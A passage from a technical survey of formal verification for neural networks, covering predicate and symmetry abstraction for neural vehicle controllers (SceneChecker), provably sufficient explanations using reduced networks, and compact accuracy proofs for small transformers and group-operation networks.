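The abstraction's predicates only roughly match where the network switches from one action to another. In *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification*, Vinzent, Wu and colleagues (2023) studied how to choose predicates that suit the policy. *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* replaces the network with a collection of decision trees and Marabou with a solver for such trees.

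Under the 2023 definition, a policy that chooses an impossible action gets stuck, and this counts as safe because the policy never reaches an unsafe state. Vinzent and Hoffmann (2024), in *Neural Action Policy Safety Verification*, also extend the method so that the policy chooses only among possible actions. They report a speed-up of several orders of magnitude over a basic implementation of this restriction, with running times close to those without it.

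### One manoeuvre at many waypoints

Predicate abstraction refines its groups after each failed proof. For vehicles, symmetry can provide groups from the start, because driving 10 m north is the same manoeuvre as driving 10 m east. *Symmetry Abstractions for Hybrid Systems and their Applications* (Sibai and Mitra, 2020) applies this idea to hybrid automata, which model systems that move continuously within a mode and sometimes switch modes. Each mode represents a waypoint or a leg of a route.

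Let ξ(x, p, t) be the vehicle's state at time t if it starts in state x and mode p. A symmetry is an invertible change γ of the state, with a matching change ρ of the mode, such that

γ(ξ(x, p, t)) = ξ(γ(x), ρ(p), t)

For example, if γ shifts the vehicle and ρ shifts the waypoint by the same amount, the whole trajectory shifts with them. The same holds for sets of states. If Reach(K, p, T) contains every state that the vehicle can reach from the start set K in mode p within time T, then

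Reach(γ(K), ρ(p), T) = γ(Reach(K, p, T))

so a tool can compute the reachable states once and transform the result for every symmetric mode.

Suppose a vehicle drives 100 legs of 10 m each, with a quarter turn to the left or right between legs. The verifier describes each leg in its own coordinates, with the endpoint at the origin and the leg along one axis. All the legs then look the same, so the verifier only needs to analyze one. At the start of a leg, the vehicle is within 0.5 m of the waypoint and within 10° of the previous leg's direction. Suppose a reachability tool shows that from any such state the vehicle stays within 2 m of the leg and finishes within 0.5 m of its end and within 10° of its direction. The vehicle then begins the next leg in the set of starting states that the tool has already covered, so the analysis has reached a fixed point. This one computation covers all 100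 legs, and would also cover a route that never ends. To check an obstacle near leg 37, the verifier only has to transform the computed set to that leg's position.

Unlike the exact rule for symmetric inputs, this grouping is an over-approximation. The vehicle's motion is symmetric, but the route and the obstacles usually aren't. In an example by Sibai and Mitra, a robot drives around a rectangle with sides of 3 and 5. If each waypoint is a mode and the symmetries are shifts, the four modes become one, in which the robot always drives to the origin. When it arrives, the model moves it to a starting area 3 or 5 units from the origin in one of four directions. The abstraction doesn't record which waypoint the robot just reached, so it allows all four starting areas, including orders of waypoints that never occur on the real route. If the modes are instead the legs of the route, and the symmetries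 include rotations as well as shifts, there is one representative for each leg length: 3, 5, and √5 for the initial approach.

On an S-shaped route with 16 legs, the choice of symmetries strongly affected precision. The error is the average excess volume of the sets in which the robot starts each leg.

| Method | Legs computed directly | Time | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No symmetry | 16 | 1.3 min | – |
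| Shifts | 5 | 0.14 min | 23.4% |
| Shifts and rotations | 3 | 0.14 min | 140.8% |

Adding rotations reduced the number of computations but saved no time, and it made the sets much larger. To compare times fairly, these runs used simulations surrounded by small boxes instead of the reachability tool, so they measure the work saved and are not proofs. None of the runs involved a neural network.

Symmetry can remove dimensions as well as modes. In *Exploiting symmetry for discrete-time reachability computations*, Maidens and Arcak (2018) study two vehicles, one of which tries to get the other into its camera's view. The vehicles' positions and headings make six dimensions, but three are enough because only the relative position and heading matter. With 51 grid points per dimension, this reduces the grid from about 17.6 billion points to 132,651. The ACAS Xu networks benefit from the same idea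 because their inputs are the distance and angles between two aircraft, not the aircraft's coordinates.

### What the vehicle and the controller must satisfy

The symmetry has to hold for the vehicle and its controller together. For a vehicle whose state changes at the rate g(x, u) under the command u, and a controller that gives the command h(x, p) in mode p, two conditions are enough:

- If γ transforms the state and a matching map β transforms the command, the vehicle's motion transforms in the same way. For a rotation γ this means γ(g(x, u)) = g(γ(x), β(u)).
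- The controller responds to a transformed situation with the transformed command: h(γ(x), ρ(p)) = β(h(x, p)).

The second condition is a form of equivariance. Sibai, Li and Mitra (2020), in *SceneChecker*, examine it for a quadrotor whose network has two hidden layers of 20 tanh neurons. The network receives the difference between the quadrotor's state and the path it should follow. A shift changes both equally and leaves the difference unchanged, so the condition holds for shifts whatever the weights are.

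The condition fails for rotations, and Sibai and colleagues give a counterexample. Training could not have fully fixed this, because the network picks one of eight fixed commands, and rotating a command by a small angle generally gives one that is not one of the eight.

Their remedy is to wrap the network in two transformations. The new controller rotates the situation into the representative's coordinates, runs the network there, and rotates the command back:

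h′(x, p) = β⁻¹(h(γ(x), ρ(p)))

This runs the network only once per decision, unlike averaging over the group. However, the wrapped controller can behave differently from the original, so a proof about the wrapped controller applies to the quadrotor only if the quadrotor flies with the wrapper.

### Splitting a representative that is too coarse

SceneChecker combines symmetry abstraction with refinement. The user supplies a route, obstacles, a model of the vehicle and the symmetries, and the tool then works as follows:

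1. Group all symmetric legs under one representative, and collect the obstacles near any of these legs around it.
2. Compute the representative's reachable states with an existing tool. If they miss every obstacle, continue with the modes that can follow.
3. If they hit an obstacle and the representative stands for more than one leg, divide its legs into two groups and start again.
4. If it stands for a single leg, try to split a representative earlier on the route. If none is left to split, return "unknown".

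In the example with 100 legs, suppose an obstacle is 1.5 m to the left of a leg that follows a left turn. The vehicle starts the leg still pointing to the right of it, so it swings out to the right and misses the obstacle. But the representative also covers legs after right turns, where the vehicle swings out to the left by up to 2 m. The abstraction therefore reports a collision. Separating legs after left turns from legs after right turns would remove this false alarm.

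SceneChecker's published procedure divides the legs in half without using the false collision to decide which legs belong together. It may therefore need several splits, but seven are always enough to isolate one leg out of 100. A split only narrows what the abstraction allows, and once every leg has its own representative, the abstraction adds no error. So if the underlying tool can prove a scenario safe on its own, SceneChecker can too.

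The tool never reports a scenario as unsafe, because a collision found on a single leg might still come from the reachability tool's errors. It also doesn't check the symmetries the user supplies, and a false one could lead it to report an unsafe route as safe. The symmetries used in the paper were checked by hand.

### Scenarios with neural controllers

Three of the quadrotor network tests have a baseline. The reachability tool was DryVR. Times are in minutes, and the numbers of representatives before and after refinement are in brackets.

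| Legs in the plan | DryVR alone | SceneChecker without abstraction | With shifts | With shifts and rotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 5 | 11 | 1.85 (7 → 7) | 4.01 (1 → 4) |
| 458 | 46 | 132 | 16.72 (7 → 11) | 13.98 (1 → 8) |
| 520 | 55 | 73 | 5.32 (7 → 7) | 8.11 (1 → 7) |

SceneChecker was about ten times faster than DryVR alone on the longest plan and about three times faster on the other two. The paper's reported speed-up of more than 13 times compares SceneChecker with itself without abstraction, which was slower than DryVR. Starting from seven representatives was faster than starting from one on two of the three plans, because it needed no splits. Checking a neural controller for a car took seven splits and 5.6 minutes for 140 legs, and ten splits and 36.7 minutes for 520 legs.

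The paper's headline 20-fold speed-up comes from a car with a conventional controller on the 520-leg plan, where the time fell from 95 to 4.5 minutes. After Sibai and colleagues added obstacles to this scenario, SceneChecker needed ten splits and took 8.9 minutes with DryVR. With a different reachability tool, Flow*, it took 31.7 minutes, compared with 60.7 minutes for Flow* alone.

The plans were also well suited to the method. Shifts alone reduced 458 legs to seven representatives, so the plan contained only seven different combinations of direction and length. Adding rotations reduced them to one, so all the legs had the same length. If every leg had a different length, grouping by legs would save nothing. Using waypoints as modes avoids this problem, but then only shifts are possible.

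A larger reservation is that DryVR works from simulations and does not analyse the network's weights, so these runs include no neural network verification that bounds or splits neurons. Sibai and colleagues also tried two tools that do analyse the network, but Verisig took at least 30 minutes for fewer than five legs, and NNV's reachable sets were too large to be useful. SceneChecker accepts any reachability tool, so a better one could replace DryVR. A second version of NNV appeared in 2023, but it is unclear whether anyone has tried it with symmetry abstraction.

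Neither policy predicate abstraction nor SceneChecker has become standard. The taxonomy Marzari and colleagues published in July 2026 has only three multi-step entries, and neither approach is among them.

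## Proving explanations and accuracy with simplified models

Besides checking safety, simplified networks can help determine which parts of an input a prediction depends on and what share of all possible inputs a network gets right.

### Explanations with a guarantee

People often explain an image classification by highlighting the pixels that mattered most. Most tools that do this rely on sampling or rough approximations, so the highlighted pixels may not be enough to determine the prediction. A provable explanation is a set of input features that, when held fixed, guarantees the prediction stays the same even if the other features change. In the strictest version, the other features can take any value, while *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) lets each of them change by at most ε.

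Checking a proposed explanation takes one verification query. P fixes the features in the explanation and lets the others vary, and Q is the condition that the network predicts a different class. The set of all features always passes this test but explains nothing, so the aim is to find a minimal explanation, where dropping any feature would make the test fail.

The standard method starts with all the features fixed and tries to free them one at a time. If the verifier proves that the prediction can't change, the feature stays free. This takes one query per feature, or 784 for an MNIST image, and the queries tend to get harder as more features vary.

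A minimal explanation isn't necessarily the smallest one, because the result depends on the order in which the method tries pixels. On MNIST, explanations averaged 153 pixels when the method tried the least influential pixels first, and 231 when it went through the image in order.

### Searching on a reduced network

Bassan and colleagues run many of these queries on a smaller network built with Ladner and Althoff's method of replacing neurons with intervals. The reduced network gives each class an interval that contains the original network's score. If the predicted class's interval lies entirely above all the others, the original network must choose the same class. An explanation that is sufficient for the reduced network is therefore sufficient for the original.

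The reverse doesn't hold, so the method refines the network when a proof fails:

1. Try to free a feature, starting with a network that keeps 10% of the neurons.
2. If the proof succeeds, free the feature for good.
3. If it fails, run the original network on the counterexample. If the prediction changes there too, the feature must stay in the explanation.
4. If the counterexample is spurious, restore another 10% of the neurons and try the same feature again.

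Suppose a network predicts class A when the following margin is positive:

m = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₃) + 0.5

All inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the input to explain is (1, 1, 1), where m = 0.5. The reduced network replaces the second neuron with its range.

- **x₁:** If x₁ varies, the second neuron ranges over [1, 2]. At x₁ = 0 the reduced network allows m = 1 − 2 + 0.5 = −0.5, but the original gives 0.5, so the counterexample is spurious. Once the method restores the neuron, x₁ cancels out and becomes free.
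- **x₂:** At x₂ = 0 the original network gives m = −0.5, so x₂ must stay.
- **x₃:** With x₂ fixed, lowering x₃ only raises m, so x₃ becomes free.

The explanation is x₂ alone. Without refinement, it would have been x₁ and x₂, which is sufficient but not minimal. Refinement makes explanations smaller, although a spurious counterexample triggers it, not the size of the explanation.

### Sizes, times and baselines

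Bassan and colleagues compared their method with the standard one, using the verifier CORA for both. GTSRB is a dataset of traffic signs.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels per image | 784 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Time limit for the sizes below | 100 s | 1,000 s | 10,000 s |
| Explanation size, standard method | 408.7 | 448.7 | 502.4 |
| Explanation size, with refinement | 204.4 | 308.2 | 230.6 |
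| Average time to finish, standard method | 208 s | 1,838 s | 23,504 s |
| Average time to finish, with refinement | 122 s | 1,181 s | 10,235 s |

Refinement cut the average time by 41%, 36% and 56%. Its explanations are smaller only because it is faster. Both methods try the features in the same order, so they would reach the same explanation if the verifier had enough time to answer every query.

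The gain also depends on the activation function. The MNIST network in the table uses sigmoids. On a ReLU version with a 20-second limit, refinement reduced the average explanation size only from 440 to 380 pixels. On an aircraft navigation network, Bassan and colleagues report 36 seconds per explanation, compared with 8,815 seconds in an earlier paper. This comparison is weaker because they took the older time from that paper, which gives no explanation size.

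Anchors and SIS, two popular methods that don't prove their explanations are sufficient, rarely found sufficient ones. Anchors succeeded on 25% of MNIST images, 3% of CIFAR-10 images and 17% of traffic signs, and SIS on 22%, 0% and 6%. Anchors took about a second or less per image. SIS took 323 seconds on MNIST, longer than the provable method.

The guarantee covers only small changes to each input value, up to a limit ε of 0.01 on MNIST and GTSRB and 0.001 on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the average explanation grew from 59 pixels at ε = 0.007 to 219 at ε = 0.012. A short explanation may therefore result more from a small ε than from the network itself, and a pixel outside the explanation could still change the prediction if its value changed by more than ε.

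### When the verifier runs out of time

A minimal explanation requires a definite answer for every feature, but verifiers often time out on large networks. The standard method then keeps the feature in the explanation, where it looks just like a feature that is known to matter. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, sort the features into three groups instead:

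- **Invariants**, for which the verifier has a proof.
- **Counterfactuals**, for which it has found a change that alters the prediction.
- **Unknowns**, for which it has neither.

In later queries, the unknowns may vary along with the invariants, which enlarges the region and makes counterexamples easier to find but proofs harder. In a small example with nine features, the standard explanation is features 6, 7 and 9. The new version adds feature 8, but it also shows that only 6, 8 and 9 have counterexamples, while 7 is unknown.

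Their algorithm, FaVeX, speeds up the search without merging neurons. It tests features in batches, halving a batch when a proof fails, and reuses branches from earlier queries. It also runs a restricted adversarial attack to find counterexamples sooner. On an MNIST network with about 230,000 ReLUs, the standard explanation of one image covered much of the picture, while the counterfactuals covered only a small part and pointed to a recognizable change in the digit. The radius was 0.25, much larger than the 0.01 that Bassan and colleagues used on MNIST, but the network came from research on training networks to be easy to certify.

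### Compact proofs of accuracy

All the proofs above concern inputs close to one example. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) instead proves a lower bound on a network's accuracy over every possible input. Its simplified model comes from mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what algorithm a trained network's weights implement.

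Each proof combines a program that computes a number from the weights with a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. A record of the program's run completes the proof, so a faster program gives a shorter proof. The possible programs range from one that runs the network on every input and gets the exact accuracy to one that returns zero, a valid but useless bound.

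The test case was a small transformer that reads K numbers and outputs the largest. With K = 4 and numbers from 0 to 63, there are about 16.8 million possible inputs. The transformer has one layer, one attention head and 8,320 weights. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of these models from different random starting points, and the models' average accuracy was 99.92%.

All of them work in much the same way. The attention head gives larger numbers more weight, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and raises the output score of the numbers it attends to. For the input 5, 9, 3, 10, about 77% of the attention goes to 10 and 22% to 9, so 10 gets the highest score. A direct path from the last number to the output, which bypasses attention, has little effect.

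### Shorter proofs and looser bounds

The first shortcut reduces the number of inputs to check. Instead of the input 50, 7, 20, 31, the proof can check 50, 7, 7, 31 and 50, 20, 20, 31. This works because attention computes a weighted average whose weights depend almost entirely on the numbers, not on their order. Before the weights are scaled to add up to 1, the right answer's lead over any other answer on the original input is the average of its leads on the two simpler inputs. If 50 leads on both, it therefore also leads on the original. The proof needs to check only inputs with at most three different numbers, and it assumes the least favorable order to cover the small effects of position.

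This "cubic" proof still checks every combination of three numbers. The "sub-cubic" proofs avoid that by using more of the explanation. For example, they group all sufficiently small third numbers and assume the worst effect any of them could have.

Bounding the parts of an expression separately can give a looser bound than necessary, as it does when a method replaces neurons with independent intervals. Suppose a proof needs the minimum of y + (−y + z), where y lies between 0 and 10 and z between −1 and 1. The minimums of the two terms are 0 and −11, so the bound is −11, although the true minimum is −1. Averaging the second term over z gives −y. Adding this average to the first term and subtracting it from the second leaves 0 and z, which give the exact bound of −1. Gross and colleagues call this the "mean+diff trick".

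| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% (exact) |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the mean+diff trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Simplified attention scores | 2²² | 67.5% |
| Simplified attention scores and direct path | 2²¹ | 61.0% |

The cubic proof takes about four million times less computation than brute force and loses less than five percentage points of accuracy. Cutting computation by another factor of 16 loses another 25 points. The proofs in the last two rows simplify further without saving any computation over the plain sub-cubic proof, partly because they still multiply out the matrices that copy numbers to the output. Gross and colleagues do not have a good enough explanation of that part to shorten it.

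### Errors without structure

The simplification replaces a 64 × 64 table of attention scores with its dominant pattern, in which the score depends only on the size of the number receiving attention. This pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next one, so the approximation is good, but it is hard to prove this without computing the whole table.

The table is the product of four smaller matrices. Removing the main pattern from each one leaves small errors that look like noise. A proof that uses only the sizes of these errors has to cover the worst way they could combine. The resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proved accuracy became trivial.

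Each entry in the product of two 32 × 32 matrices is a sum of 32 terms. If every term is 1 or −1, the sum can be as large as 32, but with random signs its size is typically about √32, or 5.7. Multiplying four matrices takes three such multiplications, so by a rough estimate the worst case exceeds the typical one by a factor of about 180. The gap would be wider for deeper networks, which need more multiplications.

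Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there is no short explanation of why such errors cancel. They suggest replacing worst-case bounds with estimates of typical errors, but the results would no longer be proofs.

### Using approximate symmetry

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) proves accuracy bounds for networks that have learned a symmetry. The task is to combine two reorderings of five objects into the single reordering with the same effect. The 120 possible reorderings form the group S₅, so there are 14,400 input pairs. The networks have one hidden layer and score each of the 120 possible answers.

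In an idealized version of these networks, the score of an answer z for the inputs x and y depends only on w = x⁻¹zy⁻¹. The right answer is z = xy, which makes w the identity. Every pair of inputs therefore produces the same 120 scores, assigned to different answers, and the right answer always scores highest by the same margin.

The networks achieve this with circuits that penalize w for moving objects. In the simplest circuit, each object has a number, and whenever w sends an object to the place of one with a lower number, it incurs a penalty equal to the difference. With the numbers 1 to 5, the identity has no penalty, and exchanging objects 3 and 4 has a penalty of 1. Any reordering that moves something must send at least one object to the place of a lower-numbered one, so the smallest margin is 1 for all 14,400 pairs.

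A trained network has this symmetry only approximately, so the verifier compares it with the ideal network:

1. Build the ideal network from the explanation and check that it has the required structure.
2. Run it once to find the margin M.
3. For each pair of inputs, compute an upper limit L on how much of this margin the trained network could lose.
4. Report the share of pairs for which M is greater than L.

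If M is 1 and L is 0.7 for some pair, the trained network must give the right answer on that pair. The verifier compares the network directly with an exactly symmetric one, so errors don't add up over a sequence of symmetries, as they would in a proof that checks only the generators. The bound still holds if the explanation is wrong, though it may be useless.

### Half of the networks

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₅. Their verifier took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every input. In theory the speedup grows in proportion to the size of the group, but here it was only about threefold. The verifier also receives the explanation, so it does not have to find one.

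The proof gave a bound of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks. The networks' true accuracy averaged 100%, but the bound averaged only 50.4% because it was close to zero for about half of them. Many of these networks did not fit the explanation. Some lacked part of the expected circuit, and in others a quantity that should have been constant across a circuit's neurons varied. On the 55 networks with neither fault, the bound averaged 91.7%.

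Brute force takes two seconds on this task, so the proofs are more useful for testing the explanation than for saving time. Wu and colleagues also built a verifier from an earlier explanation of the same kind of network, but it proved nothing about any of the networks. They don't treat this as strong evidence against the earlier explanation, because their translation of it into a proof may have been too pessimistic. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that compact proofs are a promising way to compare explanations, but their argument is philosophical and Jaburi is also an author of the S₅ study.

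Researchers have so far written such proofs by hand, and *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies this as the main obstacle to applying them to larger models. The paper proposes deriving the proofs from a sparse crosscoder, a second network trained to describe the first using a set of features, only a few of which are active at once. The features are shared across layers, which makes them better suited to a proof than features that describe a single layer. The proofs for Max-of-K and S₅ cover only one-layer networks. The largest network in the studies above has about 230,000 ReLUs, and the proofs for it cover only small changes to individual images.
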